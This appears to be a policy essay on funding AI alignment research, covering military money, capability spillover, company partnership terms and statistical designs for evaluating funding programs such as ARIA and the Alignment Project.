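The organizers replied that AICRAFT was basic research, in the same budget category as grants from the National Science Foundation. They added that the military would build AI systems with or without alignment researchers, so a boycott would only make those systems less reliable. They also saw the military as an unusually motivated customer, since it can't deploy a system that might pursue hidden goals.

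The reply is convincing for published basic research, because any military can use such work no matter who paid for it. It is less convincing about later uses, because the budget category describes how early the research is, not how people will eventually use it, and DARPA also funds more applied work. More reliable control might also lead a military to deploy weapons it would otherwise have held back, and the organizers do not address this possibility in their argument about a boycott.

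A government can design a good program without settling this argument. Some capable researchers will refuse military money, so the government should offer a civilian grant for the same kind of work. Military funders can also commit in writing, before anyone applies, to keeping the results unclassified and letting researchers publish them.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI systems more powerful, an effect called capability spillover. One possible example is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work on making training more predictable, which the Alignment Project funds. The AI Security Institute says this work will also test whether a change to attention blocks, a core part of most language models, can speed up training and improve performance.

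If the change reduced the computing needed for training by 10%, a company planning to spend $1 billion on a training run could save $100 million or train a more capable model for the same money. The safety benefit is less direct, because researchers would still have to show that more predictable training lets developers steer a model toward better behavior. Companies could be using the faster method years before anyone knows whether it helps with safety.

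Some researchers accept this drawback because companies adopt a safety method more readily when it also improves their products. Training models on human judgments, for example, was partly a safety idea, and it helped turn language models into useful chatbots. Companies also spend far more on faster training than any public program does, so a public project may bring an advance forward by only a few months. That looks worthwhile if the project also brings a good safety method forward by two years.

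Weighing a project's safety benefits against how much it speeds up AI progress is easy to abuse, since applicants can claim some eventual safety benefit for almost any AI research. Such research is often certain to speed up progress, even when its safety benefit is only a hope, and faster progress leaves less time for all other safety research. A program should therefore screen proposals for capability spillover itself instead of leaving the judgment to applicants, who have an interest in getting funded.

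Reviewers can ask whether a developer who cared only about performance would use the result immediately. If so, they can ask whether the safety question depends on the part that improves performance. The Stanford team might be able to test predictability without the faster attention blocks, or it might need them to run experiments on large enough models. If the team doesn't need them, the funder can leave them out of the grant. If it does, the funder has to decide whether the safety result justifies the speedup. The funder should repeat these questions halfway through the grant, because researchers often discover a speedup they weren't looking for.

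Another option is to keep the research secret. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes the security it wanted for the £18 million machine learning organization that it later canceled. Staff would have worked in a secure environment to keep trained models, and even most of their concrete ideas for algorithms, from leaking. ARIA expected the organization to keep most inventions as trade secrets, and wanted a board that would put the public interest first when deciding what to release.

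Secrecy would have limited spillover, but outside scientists could not have checked the work or built on it. It can also hide failures. A funder does better to reserve secrecy for the few projects expected to have a large effect on capability. For others, the funder can publish the safety results at once and hold back the details of any speedup for a fixed period. An independent reviewer should decide what to hold back, so that a company can't use spillover as an excuse to delay an embarrassing paper.

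### Terms for a partnership

Companies should pay into a common pool, with no conditions on topics or teams, before the program invites proposals. Even governments find this hard to accept. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, was to contribute up to $1 million to the Alignment Project specifically for Canadian research. Taxpayers may like such an earmark, but allowing it makes it harder to refuse a company that wants to reserve money for a favorite topic.

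A program could also cap each company's share. If OpenAI had been limited to 10% of the Alignment Project's total, it could have given about £2.4 million, and the fund would have lost £3.2 million, enough for about seven average projects. A multi-year commitment that the company must pay regardless of the findings would cost the program less than a cap and still reduce the pressure to please a donor.

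Every applicant should see the publication terms before writing a full proposal. Researchers should have the right to publish all their results, including failures, subject only to short delays, like those in a model access agreement, to protect security and trade secrets. Funders should not be able to add restrictions later.

Recusal rules should cover advisers as well as reviewers. Yoshua Bengio is on the expert board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won one of its grants. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. A fund that excluded everyone with such ties would lose valuable expertise. The advisers may have had no part in choosing projects, and the institute could clarify their role by publishing who took part in each decision and who stepped aside.

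Programs should work with at least two companies, so that a project can continue if one withdraws. Teams can then also check whether a method works on models from different developers. Some projects should have no company partner, so that programs can study topics that all the companies would prefer to avoid. Rivals that share information may also need protection from antitrust law. SEMATECH had a partial exemption, which American research consortia can obtain by registering.

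Finally, someone has to plan how results will reach products. ARPA-E's startups patented more than similar companies but had no clear commercial advantage, and good alignment research could also fail to reach products. When asked how the Alignment Project would make its results practical for developers and regulators, the AI Security Institute pointed to its selection criterion on useful outputs but described no specific measures. SEMATECH was more active. Its engineers on loan took what they had learned back to their employers, and in a survey that Irwin and Klenow cite, executives at member companies said SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

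An alignment program could copy this by asking two companies to assign an engineer to each applied project. Before the award, the engineers would state what a method has to achieve. For software that watches AI agents for sabotage, they might require it to catch 90% of planted cases, add no more than 5% to running costs, and raise a false alarm on at most one task in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose agents do a million tasks a day could still get up to 1,000 false alarms a day.

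In the last six months of the project, each engineer would help the team try the method on one of the company's current models. The company would then have 90 days to state publicly whether it will use the method and, if not, why. If the method were too expensive, the next team would know what to improve. If it met every requirement and the company still refused, regulators would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

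## Evaluating the program itself

Even if developers adopt some of a program's methods, the government still has to find out whether the program was a good way to spend the money by comparing its results with what another funding method would have produced. This comparison is hardest for the rare great successes, which matter most.

### Why one program's record says little

If one alignment project in 100 changes how companies build AI, a program of 60 projects, the size of the Alignment Project's first round, has a 45% chance of producing at least one such success. (The chance that all 60 fall short is 0.99^60, or 55%.) If a better funding method doubled the success rate to 2%, the chance would rise only to 70%.

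Suppose two governments fund 60 projects each, one with the 1% method and the other with the 2% method. The better method will produce more great successes only 51% of the time. The two will tie 31% of the time, usually at zero or one, and the worse method will produce more 18% of the time. Telling the methods apart reliably would take about 2,300 projects under each, nearly five times as many as ARPA-E had funded by the end of 2015. A program's record is even less informative if its projects all rely on the same technique, because they will tend to succeed or fail together.

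Great successes can also take decades to recognize. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives the example of magnetic tape, which in the mid-1980s still stored less information per dollar than printed paper and seemed to have stopped improving. By the mid-1990s it had overtaken paper, after more than 40 years of development. AI changes faster, but a theorem about supervising AI may matter only for systems that nobody has built yet.

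ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, told members of Parliament that the agency should run a program only if its success would justify ARIA's existence even if everything else failed (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). This is a sensible standard for choosing programs, but it gives an evaluator almost nothing to measure in the first few years. An agency that met it could report ten years of failures, as could one that wasted its money.

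### What a program can test

Evaluators can learn more from an outcome that happens often. For an alignment program, this might be whether an independent team reproduces a project's main result on a new model within two years. Suppose 30% of projects manage this under the usual funding method, and the government hopes that a new method will raise the share to 45%. The number of projects it needs under each method is roughly

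*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. In words, multiply each method's success rate by its failure rate and add the two products. Then multiply by 7.85 and divide by the square of the difference between the success rates. Here the products are 0.21 and 0.2475, and the answer is about 160 projects under each method.

The 7.85 comes from the conventions that evaluators should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none.

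| Success rate under the new method, if the old one achieves 30% | Projects needed under each method |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 350 |
| 45% | About 160 |
| 50% | About 90 |
| 60% | About 40 |
| 64% | About 30 |

A program that splits 60 projects evenly between two methods can reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more. Few changes in funding practice will more than double a success rate, so the usual finding will be "no significant difference", which officials may wrongly take as evidence that the two methods are equally good.

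Five funders could reach 160 projects under each method by pooling their data, if each had 32. Each should assign projects to the two methods at random within its own program and calculate the difference there, so that a richer country or an easier topic doesn't distort the comparison. The funders can then average the five differences. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success and when to measure it. A single funder with 20 projects a year under each method would need eight years of awards to reach 160.

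Records from different funders can be pooled. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* reports on a study that combined records from several funders and countries and found that scientists who win money early in their careers are more likely to win it again later. But *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes that studies comparing whole funding systems have been scarce.

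Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA-style agencies could easily test different manager terms, review frequencies, project lengths and project budgets. Manager terms are harder to test than review frequencies. An agency can assign quarterly reviews to some projects and twice-yearly reviews to others, so every project adds evidence. But a manager's term applies to all of that manager's projects, and ARPA-E has only about 15 managers at a time. Giving half of them longer terms would mean comparing seven people with eight, however many projects they ran.

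Prizes can be easier to test because one contest may attract hundreds of entrants. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) lists a project by Nesta, a British innovation charity, to run randomized trials inside challenge prizes. The trials will compare how different prize structures affect participation and the quality of the work.

### Designs, from strongest to weakest

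When a funder draws lots among similarly good proposals, only chance separates the winners from the losers. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and researchers followed 88 shortlisted applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations, so winning had no clear effect, but the true ratio for papers could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. Philip Clarke of HERC, an Oxford health economics center that took part, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, in which case the trial measured the effect of winning this grant, not of having research money at all.

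A much larger trial is under way in Britain. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. The latest round drew over 1,100 applications, and about 60% usually pass the quality check, so a single draw can include about 660 people. Since the lottery began, applications have risen by about 70%, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage has risen from 11% to 17%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the increases. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly to measure its effect on research, which is not yet known.

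Comparing lottery winners with losers shows whether the award helped, but not whether a manager chooses well. A program could test both by copying the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery, could randomised funding go mainstream?*, the foundation's panel picks the strongest proposals for half the money, then a lottery picks the other winners from the remaining proposals, excluding weak ones.

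In an alignment program, the manager would choose half the projects and a lottery would choose the other half. Both halves would get the same money and supervision, so if the manager's picks did better, that would suggest good judgment. ARPA-E's records could not provide this comparison. However, the manager might favor their own picks after the award, so the program should log how much help each team gets, and the people who grade the results shouldn't know how a project was chosen. If the manager is a better judge than chance, the lottery will also make the program miss some good projects.

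**Comparison around a funding cutoff.** A funder that won't use a lottery can compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as in the Air Force study. This requires a strict ranking and usually several times as many applicants as a lottery does. It also shows little about the best proposals, which are far above the cutoff.

The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* describes a comparison of young Dutch researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. The winners received more funding later, partly because the losers applied less often for other grants. An award can therefore look more effective than it is if rejection discourages the comparison group. An alignment program would need to know whether its rejections have this effect, because driving out good newcomers would harm a small field.

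In a **matched comparison**, evaluators compare funded projects with similar ones elsewhere, as in the studies of ARPA-E, but they can't adjust for promise that only the program managers saw.

Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, which offers small grants for risky research and chooses the final recipients by lottery. Citations varied significantly more among its projects than among those funded by the fund's conventional grants. A funder hoping for rare successes wants this wider spread, and evaluators can measure it years before a great success appears. But the program attracts different applicants than the conventional grants do, which may explain some of the difference.

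In a case review, experts read a program's work closely and can notice problems that a success rate hides, such as a method that works only because the test was easy. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that reviewers of Britain's national AI institute found scientific excellence but wanted clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money. A later academic review found the institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Neither group of reviewers could observe what other researchers would have done with the same money. A program can make expert review more convincing by choosing the projects for review at random instead of submitting its favorites, and by including some rejected proposals that other funders paid for.

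### What to record from the first day

Most of these comparisons become impossible if nobody kept the right records. A program should keep:

- **All review scores and comments, including those for rejected proposals.** The review form should stay the same from year to year. Goldstein and Kearney had to leave out two ARPA-E programs whose review questions didn't fit the usual format, and to convert older yes-or-no ratings into numbers.
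- **The manager's reasons for each decision.** The manager should write them down before the award, since it is easy to invent good reasons once a project has succeeded.
- **What rejected applicants did next.** They may have found other money, dropped the idea or left the field.
- **Every change to a project.** The record should include the old and new targets, the date and the reason.
- **The access each team actually received.** If a company promised a model in January and delivered it in June, the delay may explain a failure better than the method does.
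- **Use of results by developers.** The program should note which company tried a method, on which model, and whether it was still using the method a year later.

These records contain unpublished ideas and criticism of named people. Goldstein and Kearney assembled their data during two visits to ARPA-E and removed identifying details before taking it away. Removing names would protect alignment researchers less, because colleagues in such a small field could recognize many projects from their topics. Outside analysts could instead work with the full records on the program's computers and take away only summary statistics. The application form should explain this and ask permission for later contact. Refusing should not affect an applicant's chances.

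Following rejected applicants takes little of their time if evaluators get most of the information from public records of papers and grants. A ten-minute survey of the roughly 740 people the Alignment Project turned down would take about 123 hours in total. Paying each person £50 would cost £37,000, or about 0.14% of the £27 million fund. People who have left the field are probably the least likely to answer, so evaluators should try hardest to reach them.

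### Who should judge, and when

ARIA has unusual protection from outside review. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) from DSIT, the science department that sponsors the agency, sets the first formal review for 2032. The department can start an earlier one only if ARIA agrees. ARIA is also exempt from freedom-of-information law, and the government says the agency is responsible for evaluating its own programs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

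The head of the National Audit Office can still examine ARIA's value for money, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can summon its chief executive. In Grove's *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (2026), the former science minister George Freeman argues that ARIA's leaders must explain their strategy to parliamentary committees. The leaders had appeared before the science committee five months earlier. But a hearing is a poor substitute for an evaluation, because committee members mostly have to rely on what the agency tells them.

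ARIA has begun to evaluate itself more systematically. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says it introduced an annual evaluation of each program and benchmarks for projects. Its published results are still mostly administrative, such as launching eight programs against a target of seven and responding to 96% of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days. Grove reports that ARIA is also adding interim measures of new research communities, new technical capabilities and private investment. These could help in some fields, but private investment is a poor guide to the value of alignment research that has no buyers.

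Unlike a separate agency, the AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so auditors and members of Parliament scrutinize it mainly as part of that department. NAO's *Science and innovation* lists a financial audit of the department's accounts from July 2026, but such an audit doesn't evaluate research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covers AI safety but is mainly about how to regulate companies. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, the organizations that have adopted its testing tools and the specialists it has hired. This evidence concerns its testing work and recruitment, and does little to show whether its grants were well chosen.

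ARIA's first formal review comes about five years after Safeguarded AI ends. That is a reasonable time to check whether anyone still uses the program's tools, but too late to improve the program. An alignment program could schedule three evaluations. After one year, evaluators would check whether teams have their money, staff and model access. After three years, they would measure intermediate outcomes such as replication. After about eight years, they would look for lasting use and great successes.

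The same evaluator should plan all three before the first award and publish the plan, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure later. A body outside the program, such as the National Audit Office, should appoint the evaluator. The team needs a statistician as well as alignment researchers, who could come from abroad and should have no grants from the program or shares in AI companies.

### Caution and public money

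Many people who run ARPA-style agencies worry that managers who expect an evaluator to count their successes will fund projects that are sure to succeed. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies' reviewers that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency seeking transformational innovations. ARIA's founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, similarly told the parliamentary committee that decisions by committee would produce less varied research. For that reason, the expert group that oversees ARIA's climate-cooling program cannot stop a project, though it can voice concerns publicly at any time.

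The worry is reasonable, but an agency that avoids evaluation will still be judged. Grove reports that when President Trump tried to eliminate ARPA-E's budget in 2017, its defenders pointed to the $1.8 billion in private money that its projects had attracted. That figure was persuasive, although it doesn't show what ARPA-E caused. An alignment program will rarely have such a number, so without careful records it would have to defend itself with anecdotes. Taxpayers can also fairly ask what they are getting for sums like the £1.2 billion that ARIA is due to receive over four years, especially when other researchers are losing grants.

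Managers have less reason to be cautious if evaluators judge the whole portfolio and keep individual project results out of decisions about managers' jobs. Azoulay and colleagues point out that because managers serve short terms, their next job already depends less on whether their program succeeds. This encourages boldness but also makes managers less accountable, so someone should check whether their decisions were careful and honest. Applicants need similar protection. Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as energy secretary, told Grove that the agency withdrew money from projects that failed but did not hold a daring failure against a team's next proposal.

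Managers also need to be free to leave money unspent. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £152 million of an authorized £184 million, and says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because adjusting or stopping projects is part of getting value for money.

Evaluators should also expect failures. About a quarter of the researchers funded by Austria's 1000 Ideas program said their projects missed their original aims, though many of these projects still led to new methods or collaborations. If nearly every project in an exploratory alignment program meets its goals, evaluators should ask whether the goals were too easy.
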